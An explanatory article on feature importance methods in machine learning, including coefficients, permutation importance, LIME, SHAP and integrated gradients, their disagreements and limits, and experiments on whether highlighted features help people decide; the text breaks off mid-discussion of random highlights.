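# Feature importance explanations: what they show, how much they help people, and why they do not say why a feature matters

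## What is a feature importance explanation, and what does it leave out?

A feature importance explanation shows how much each part of an input counted in a machine learning model's prediction. For a text, it usually highlights certain words in colour; for a medical record, it might be a bar chart with one bar each for age, blood pressure and so on. The technique, also called feature attribution, comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of such models understandable to people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is one attribution score per feature, usually with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the effect.

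Not every model needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that people let machines sort mail by postal code without asking for explanations. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. For example, a bank cannot list in advance every way a loan model might be unfair, so someone has to look at what the model relies on.

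### A classifier that counts "problems" as praise

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, built a simple example of such a model. They took Amazon product reviews in five categories, including car parts and pet supplies, and kept those with one star, which they labeled negative, and those with five stars, which they labeled positive. The model predicts these labels from the individual words in the review, which are its features. Each word gets a number that is higher the more often it occurs in the review and lower the more common it is across all reviews.

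For each category the training data consisted of 200,000 reviews, half of them positive. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from all the words and turns the sum into a probability:

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers for the d words, b is a constant, and each w is a coefficient that weights one word. Training chooses b and the coefficients so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The model is not given the meaning of any word. A word with a large positive coefficient pushes the prediction towards "positive", and one with a large negative coefficient pushes it the other way.

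The classifiers performed well, each reaching an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 further reviews per category. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) Qu and colleagues then listed the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest. As expected, "great" was a sign of a positive review. But "problems" was also a sign of a positive review, and in reviews of car parts, "fit" was a sign of a negative one.

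Qu and colleagues call these unintuitive features because they carry information about the label in new data, but their link to it contradicts what people expect. The researchers checked that leaving out each word in their main experiment made the classifier worse by a statistically significant amount, so the model's use of these words was not simply a mistake. For example, "problems" helps to pick out satisfied customers, who write things like "no more problems".

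### One form of statement, global or local

Methods for computing feature importance differ a great deal, but they all produce statements of the form "feature x matters for label y". A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local one describes a single prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of a global explanation, and the reasons a bank turned down a particular loan application as an example of a local one. They expect global explanations to be useful for science and for detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a decision.

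The coefficient of "problems" is a global score, since the same number applies to every review. A local explanation would take one review and show how far the word moved that prediction; if the word does not occur in the review, it added nothing, however large its coefficient. (In research on the internal representations of neural networks "feature" has another sense, a pattern in the network's own activity, which is not the sense here.)

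### Three questions that "why?" can mean

Designers of AI products often present local importance scores as the answer to "why?". In *Questioning the AI*, a table by Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) pairs each kind of explanation with the user question it can answer. Global importance is paired with "how" the model works, and local importance with "why" it made this prediction. They had doubts about how far the pairing goes, and ask whether a doctor gains much from learning that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) uses "why explanation" in a similarly narrow sense, for an account of the input features or the model logic that led to a prediction.

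Someone who looks at the review classifier and asks "why 'problems'?" may want to know any of three things.

- **About the model:** which inputs did it use, and in which direction did they push? The coefficient settles this.
- **About the data:** why did training give the word that coefficient? The answer lies in the 200,000 reviews, in how often "problems" turns up under five stars and under one star, and in what company.
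- **About the world:** why do the reviews have that pattern? This is a question about customers and how they write.

Importance scores address only the question about the model. Researchers have separate tools for tracing a prediction back to the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input, from data attribution, which scores the training examples. The simplest form of data attribution removes one training example, retrains the model and measures how much the prediction changes. These scores can rank reviews by influence, but someone still has to read the influential ones and notice what they have in common.

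Drawing conclusions about the world from the data is harder still. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) describe an imaginary researcher who uses real data from Portuguese schools to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She finds that each extra point in Portuguese goes with an extra 0.77 of a point in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). That number describes the model and, if the model fits and its assumptions hold, an association among the pupils. It does not show whether the cause is hard work, help at home or something else. Freiesleben and colleagues state that such analyses reveal only associations unless one adds further assumptions.

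She then trains a neural network on all the attributes in the data. The mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but the network's individual weights no longer correspond to anything about the pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues think researchers can still learn about the pupils from such a model by examining its behaviour as a whole with methods designed for the purpose. They object that much current work does not separate checking a model from drawing conclusions about the world, so readers cannot tell which interpretations suit which task.

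Some importance scores, however, describe the data more than the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of computing the same family of scores and conclude, from cases in credit risk and biological discovery, that the choice depends on the application. But a score that is "true to the data" is still one number per feature. It may be a better guide to how much information the word "problems" carries about the star rating, but it leaves out what that information is.

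Readers can also easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Deleting "problems" from a review lowers the predicted probability that the review is positive, but it doesn't change the customer's opinion of the product. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They say most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions researchers rarely state. The *XAI Handbook* (2021) is stricter about the word "why", which it places outside the scope of any interpretation based on correlation alone.

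Feature importance explanations can satisfy readers who already know why a feature matters. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) suggests that a why-question has been answered when the asker can no longer keep asking why. By this test, a highlight on "great" succeeds because the reader knows why happy customers use the word. A highlight on "problems" gives just as much information, but it fails because the reader can't fill in the reason. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who write on law and machine learning, call a model nonintuitive when readers can't work out why its features matter.

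### What experiments on people measure

Researchers who test whether explanations help people have several yardsticks, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The most direct measure is decision accuracy, the share of cases that a person gets right when shown the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that comparing this only with the accuracy of the person alone can make the result look better than it is. The paper tabulates earlier experiments, including one by Lai and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore ask for complementary performance, where the person and the model together are more accurate than either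 alone.

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is the opposite fault, rejecting the model when it is right. A participant's accuracy can hide both. Suppose a model is right on 80 reviews out of 100 and a participant accepts every prediction. Her accuracy is 80%, perhaps better than she would have managed alone, but she has accepted all 20 of the model's errors.

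Overreliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and found no agreement on how to measure it. Most of the experiments had participants decide in more than one step. When participants commit to an answer before seeing the model's, researchers can distinguish people the model misled from those who were already wrong, which they can't do when participants see everything at once. Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

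Forward simulation tests how well a person understands the model, rather than how well she does the task. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A participant who has learned that "problems" counts towards "positive" should predict "positive" more readily for a review containing the word, even if she can see that the customer was angry.

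Forward simulation has known weaknesses as a test. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that it is trivial when the explanation reveals the output, as some do by displaying a predicted probability. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) observes that a person could pass the test on a simple enough model by using its parameters, without understanding the features or even the subject. This second objection applies here, because a participant who has memorised which way the word "problems" pushes the prediction does well at forward simulation but may have no idea why the word appears in positive reviews.

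The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people. After their experiment, Qu and colleagues had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the system's judgements and explanations, along with questions on helpfulness and trust. It is hard to know how well such ratings reflect actual understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted sections of a curve, a task where ordinary knowledge didn't help. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their tested accuracy only in the group whose explanations were entirely correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Both results come from exploratory analyses and need repeating, but they are a reason not to treat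 either self-reports or forward simulation (predicting the system's decisions) as a measure of understanding in general.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also describe the model well or badly, regardless of how it affects people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

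They also argue against using people's performance to test faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. These highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works, but users would still make better decisions with them, because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and dismiss the silly ones. An experiment could therefore show that an explanation helps people even when it is entirely false.

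Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model instead. A common test is to remove the words with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes. Each test makes its own assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every test on every input, so they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no answer. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes how to measure faithfulness as an open question, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and different proxies for it can lead to different conclusions.

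The review classifier is easy to explain faithfully because its coefficients are the model. A display that gives "problems" a large positive score is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but most people would find it implausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those that people make. By that measure, the display would be rated lower for reporting the coefficient correctly. A more faithful method would not help the puzzled reader, because the missing information is about the data and the world.

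A language model will give a reason why a feature matters if asked. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that explanations from these models already favour plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. A fluent explanation of why happy customers write "problems" could be right or invented, and the reader would have to check the reviews to find out.

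## How are importance scores computed, and what does a score mean?

An importance score is always some version of the difference between a model's output and what that output would have been if a feature had been absent or different. Researchers call this second output the baseline. Methods differ a lot in their baselines, so a score of 0.2 for the feature "problems" means very little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

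### Coefficients of a logistic regression

What the review classifier's coefficients measure is easier to see with its formula rewritten in terms of the odds of "positive", p / (1 − p), where p is the probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

If x_j goes up by one unit and the other numbers stay the same, the log-odds go up by w_j, which multiplies the odds by e^(w_j). A textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression*, gives the example of a weight of 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, one more unit doubles the odds. Doubling the odds from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 67% to 80%, but doubling them from 20 to 40 raises it only from 95% to 98%, so a coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability.

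The baseline here is the same review with one unit less of the same word. This comparison is exact but a bit artificial. The classifier's numbers also depend on how rare a word is, so one unit is not one occurrence. And customers who add "problems" to a review also add other words, such as "no more" or "nothing but", which have their own coefficients.

### Permutation importance

Most models have no coefficients that anyone can read in this way. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, works for all of them. One measures the model's error on a set of data, shuffles the values of one feature at random among the examples, and measures the error again with the same model. For a model that predicts a number, *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) gives the score as

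importance of feature j = average over all examples of [ (y − f(x with feature j shuffled))² − (y − f(x))² ]

where y is the true value and f(x) is the prediction. The score estimates how much worse the model would do if this feature told it nothing. It is a global score and has no direction. For the review classifier, it would show that "problems" matters but not that the word counts as praise.

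Shuffling can produce examples that could not exist, such as children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026). The model was not trained on anything like them, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that its predictions there depend mostly on how the learning method extrapolates. This makes the scores of correlated features unreliable. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* shows that, in the linear case, a feature that has no influence on the outcome but is correlated with others keeps a non-zero score, however large the test set. One remedy is to restrict the shuffling so that the new examples stay close to the real data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* reports that restricted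 versions were much better at identifying the variables that had generated the outcome.

One can also retrain the model without the feature and measure how much accuracy it loses. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this "algorithm reliance", as opposed to the "model reliance" that shuffling measures. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose "refund" and "returned" always appeared in the same reviews, and a model happened to use only "refund". Shuffling "refund" would make that model much less accurate, but a model retrained without it would be just as accurate because it could use "returned" instead.

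### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single prediction by experimenting around it. For a review it works like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the review and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of "positive".
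3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies z, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the copy, g(z) is the linear formula's output, D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original review, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the importance scores. A word's score is therefore the average change in output that goes with its presence among shortened versions of this review, which serve as the baseline.

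LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes. The deletions are random, so a second run can give somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting. A linear formula may also fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the review. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure the fit and show the result to the user.

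The best-known example of LIME's use involves a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers, but not why that word worked. The researchers found the reason by checking the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

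### Shapley values, with a worked example

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a prediction, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and some baseline output. The score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction looks forbidding, but it is just the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the output when one adds feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features.

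Suppose a model's probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither "no" nor "problems" in the text, 0.40 with "no" alone, 0.45 with "problems" alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order of adding | Change from "no" | Change from "problems" |
|---|---|---|
| "no", then "problems" | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40 |
| "problems", then "no" | 0.80 − 0.45 = +0.35 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.125 | +0.175 |

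The two scores add up to 0.30, the rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Both are positive, even though each word alone lowers this model's prediction. If their separate effects simply added up, the pair would get 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35. The actual output is 0.45 higher than that, and the Shapley formula gives half of this difference (0.225) to each word, which makes both scores positive. A reader who saw only the scores would naturally but wrongly conclude that "no" is a mildly positive word and "problems" a slightly more positive one.

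A reader can't tell from the scores that this happened. Another model could output 0.625 with "no" alone, 0.675 with "problems" alone and 0.80 with both. The words contribute separately in that model, but the Shapley values are again 0.125 and 0.175. Deleting "no" from the full text lowers the prediction by 0.35 in the original model and by only 0.125 in this one. Some researchers compute separate scores for interactions between features, which would distinguish the two models.

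(The review classifier itself could not behave like the original model here. A logistic regression on single words adds up their log-odds, so two words that each lower the prediction would lower it further together, in this case to about 0.35.)

### SHAP

The example assumed that the model has an output for a text with some words missing. Many models need a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction, which they call the base value. The resulting scores, called SHAP values, add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

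Lundberg and Lee list three properties that such scores should have. The scores and the base value should sum to the model's output; a missing feature should get a score of zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its score should not fall. They prove that, among methods that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a strong reason to use Shapley values, but only once one has decided what removing a feature means, which the properties don't define.

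Tools often fill in missing features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. This produces the same impossible combinations as shuffling. The alternative is to fill in values that plausibly go with the features that are present, which makes the scores what Chen and colleagues call "true to the data". But then a word that the model ignores can get a score only because it tends to appear beside a word that the model uses.

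For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is w_j × (x_j − average of x_j). A word can therefore have a score even when it is absent from the review. The average value for "problems" is slightly above zero, so a review without the word gets a small negative score for it.

Other models are much more expensive to explain. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features, which is about a million subsets for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. Lundberg and Lee therefore sample subsets. Their Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with a different weight for each copy:

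weight = (M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features kept. Copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features get the most weight, and the fit has to match the model exactly for the full input and for the empty one. With these weights, the LIME regression yields Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, a method that takes less computation is to calculate the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each input number. A large gradient is a reasonable sign of importance, but gradients can miss features that have already had their full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

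Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the network's output at the input x minus its output at the baseline x′. The baseline represents "nothing". For an image, it can be a black picture. For a text, it can be all zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent words. A feature's score describes how much of the change in output came through that feature along the line from the baseline to the input. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 calls to the network and requires access to its gradients.

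Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide a total among the features, but they can divide it differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

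### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Scoring methods disagree even on the two-word model. The table below shows four ways to score the words for the same prediction of 0.80. The last row is a LIME-style fit with invented weights of 1 for the full text, 1/2 for each text with one word deleted, and 1/4 for the text with both deleted.

| Method | "no" | "problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word to the empty text | −0.10 | −0.05 |
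| Delete the word from the full text | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| Shapley value | +0.125 | +0.175 |
| LIME-style fit | +0.20 | +0.25 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A user who sees only one row cannot tell how different the others are.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods about how often the methods disagree in practice. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. Most minded when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or in which direction they pushed the prediction, but not when only the scores differed.

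The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, and ran the sampling methods long enough for their scores to settle. One test used a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic. For each pair of methods, they listed the 11 words with the largest scores from each and counted how many appeared at the same position in both lists. For most pairs, the share was under 10%.

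That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. If two lists are identical except that one moves the top word to the bottom, no word is in the same position and the share is zero. When Krishna and colleagues ignored the order and counted only shared words, one pair of gradient methods reached 0.61. Still, the disagreement went beyond small shifts in rank. In a dataset that described criminal defendants by only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

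Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features and the complexity of the model. The choice of baseline can explain another pattern in their results. On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. In a linear model, gradients and SmoothGrad both return the coefficient w_j, while the other two methods return w_j × x_j when the baseline is zero. Even in this simple model, a feature with a large coefficient and a small value ranks high under the first pair and low under the second.

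Users have no obvious way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to about two dozen people who work with machine learning. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Tests of faithfulness don't settle which method to use either. Researchers can create artificial data where they know which features determine the label, but, as Baer and colleagues note, even an accurate model may not use those features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes how the model is trained so that explanation methods agree about it, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is faithful.

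Near-duplicate features can also make rankings unstable, even with a single method. One model may rely on "refund" and an equally accurate one on "returned", so retraining may flip the ranking even when it describes each model faithfully. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

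### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a score can tell a user how the model would respond to a change in a feature. For example, a loan applicant with a positive score for income might want to know whether earning slightly more would help. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

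- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

If a model uses only one feature, income, completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus the average output over the baseline applicants. Suppose the output is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, so the score is +0.2. If the model is changed only for incomes far from this applicant's, and the average rises to 0.8, the score becomes −0.2, although the model treats the applicant and everyone with a similar income exactly as before. We could also reverse the slope around the applicant, so that earning a little more would now hurt, and adjust the outputs for distant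 incomes to bring the score back to +0.2. The applicant therefore can't tell from the sign of the score whether earning a little more would help.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the scores. Then

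specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting that hypothesis when the second is true. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst case over all models in the class, so the methods might work better on the models that training actually produces. It doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't undermine the coefficients of the review classifier. It also doesn't rule out other methods. Gradients, for example, reliably show whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change.

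Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks, on five tables of data (including credit approval and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and compared the scores with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as a worst case that never occurs. However, the experiments did not include text, and a feature that records only whether a word is present has too few values for the theorem to apply directly.

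The mistake they warn against occurs in serious work, including a study of cancer trials they cite, which treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They advise deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs. With 10 features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a small response over 90% of the time without false alarms. Testing a word in a review is easier, since anyone who wants to know what happens without "problems" can delete the word and run the model again.

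### From many local scores to one global score

Tools often turn local scores into a global ranking by ignoring the signs and averaging the sizes over all the training examples. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found that all ten machine learning developers they interviewed used such rankings somewhere in their work.

An average importance score doesn't show how much a feature's importance varies from person to person. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and computed SHAP values for everyone in the data. Capital gain ranked third on average but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower average than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth on average but second by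 range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme values.

This should affect text more than census data, because most words are missing from most reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "problems" moves the prediction by 0.20 in one review out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. Its average is 0.002, so it ranks below a filler word that moves the prediction by 0.01 in half of all reviews, which averages 0.005. Dropping the signs also hides the direction of each effect. If a model counts "problems" as praise after "no more" and as a complaint after "nothing but", the average shows only that the word matters.

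When seven of the developers saw rankings by average, by range and by how often a feature came in the top three, they became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. But the developers worried that they would not have time to compare several rankings in their daily work.

### Attribution for large language models

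A large language model writes text, so there is no single probability of "positive" to explain. Users also have to decide whether a feature is a token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one item), a phrase, a sentence, or a whole passage from a source pasted into the prompt.

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built CafGa, a tool that leaves this choice to the user. The user also sets a test that turns each response into a yes or a no, such as whether it contains the word "no". CafGa then deletes random combinations of segments from the prompt and asks the model for ten responses to each altered version. It uses the share of responses that pass the test as the model's output and computes the scores from that share with Kernel SHAP. This works with a commercial model whose gradients are not available.

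The number of responses needed to explain one answer depends heavily on whether the prompt is split into words or sentences. The standard software samples up to 2n + 2,048 altered prompts for n segments. For 100 words, that is up to 2,248 prompts, or 22,480 responses at ten per prompt. For five sentences, only 32 different versions of the prompt exist, so 320 responses cover them all. CafGa's interactive version limits waiting time by taking only as many samples as fit into a time limit, which makes the scores less precise. Ten responses per prompt also give only a rough estimate of the probability of a "no". If the true probability is 0.5, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.16.

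Scoring larger units of text takes less computation but shows less precisely which parts mattered. In one of Boyle and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini advised a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the right two sentences. The user could not tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish, so she split the sentences into phrases and ran the tool again. The phrases about the restaurant's only dish and about raw meat now had high scores. The new explanation also scored higher for faithfulness on a removal test (0.96, up from 0.77).

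The scores support the conclusion that the answer depended on those phrases. Boyle and colleagues make a stronger claim, taking the scores as confirmation that the model reasoned correctly. But as with "no" and "problems", separate scores don't show that the model put the facts together.

Automatic methods can also choose the units. MExGen, for example, starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the one with the highest score. This saves a lot of computation but can miss an important phrase in a paragraph that scored lower. Boyle and colleagues had four people with machine learning expertise compare explanations from MExGen, another automatic method and users of CafGa, who picked the segments by hand. The judges preferred the CafGa users' explanations 64% of the time. With so few judges, this result is only suggestive, and the study measured how helpful people found the explanations,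 not how faithful they were.

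## Do people make better decisions when the important features are shown?

Highlighting the important features has made people more accurate in some experiments, mainly those where the model was much better at the task than the participants. When people and the model are about equally good, highlights usually make little or no difference to accuracy. Many studies don't show this because they compare people who get both a prediction and an explanation with people who get neither, so any improvement due to the prediction is attributed to the explanation.

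### Spotting fake hotel reviews

The best-known favourable result comes from Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, a task on which people do little better than chance. The 1,600 reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones. A linear support vector machine trained on 80% of the reviews classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Like logistic regression, this model gives each word a single weight.

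The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of them practised on three reviews, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 20 of the 320 test reviews. There were nine versions of the display, with 80 participants for each. These are the accuracies for five of them:

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
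| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the review, using darker shades for larger weights. A simpler version highlighted the same ten words in a single colour. Neither version showed whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", since that would have revealed the prediction.

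Without the prediction, both versions of the highlights improved accuracy over the reviews alone by a small but statistically significant amount, while showing similar reviews did not. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the practice reviews. One of those was deceptive and had many highlighted occurrences of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in the test reviews. At least this participant seems to have learned a rule from a review with a known answer, which the highlights then made easier to apply.

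The prediction alone raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and adding the heatmap, which shaded only ten words, raised it by another 10.6. Adding a single sentence about the model's accuracy instead of the heatmap raised it by 12.7 points. Bansal and colleagues list 74.6% for this study in a table of experiments on explanations, but that figure comes from the version with the accuracy sentence and no highlights. Every group would have done better by accepting all the predictions.

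### Random highlights helped too

Lai and Tan also showed some participants the prediction with ten randomly chosen words shaded. These participants followed the model's prediction 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for participants who saw the real heatmap. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for participants who saw only the prediction.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the participants' decisions and worked out how much each display improved accuracy over the bare prediction:

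| Added to the prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The first two gains agree with the accuracies Lai and Tan reported (differences of 10.6 and 7.8 points). The third means that about 70% of the heatmap's benefit also appeared when the shaded words were unrelated to the model.

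Random highlights can't tell anyone whether a prediction is correct. They can still improve accuracy by making people accept more predictions, because most of the predictions are correct. Suppose participants accept a share a of the predictions, regardless of whether they are right. They are then correct whenever they accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = 0.87a + 0.13(1 − a) = 0.13 + 0.74a

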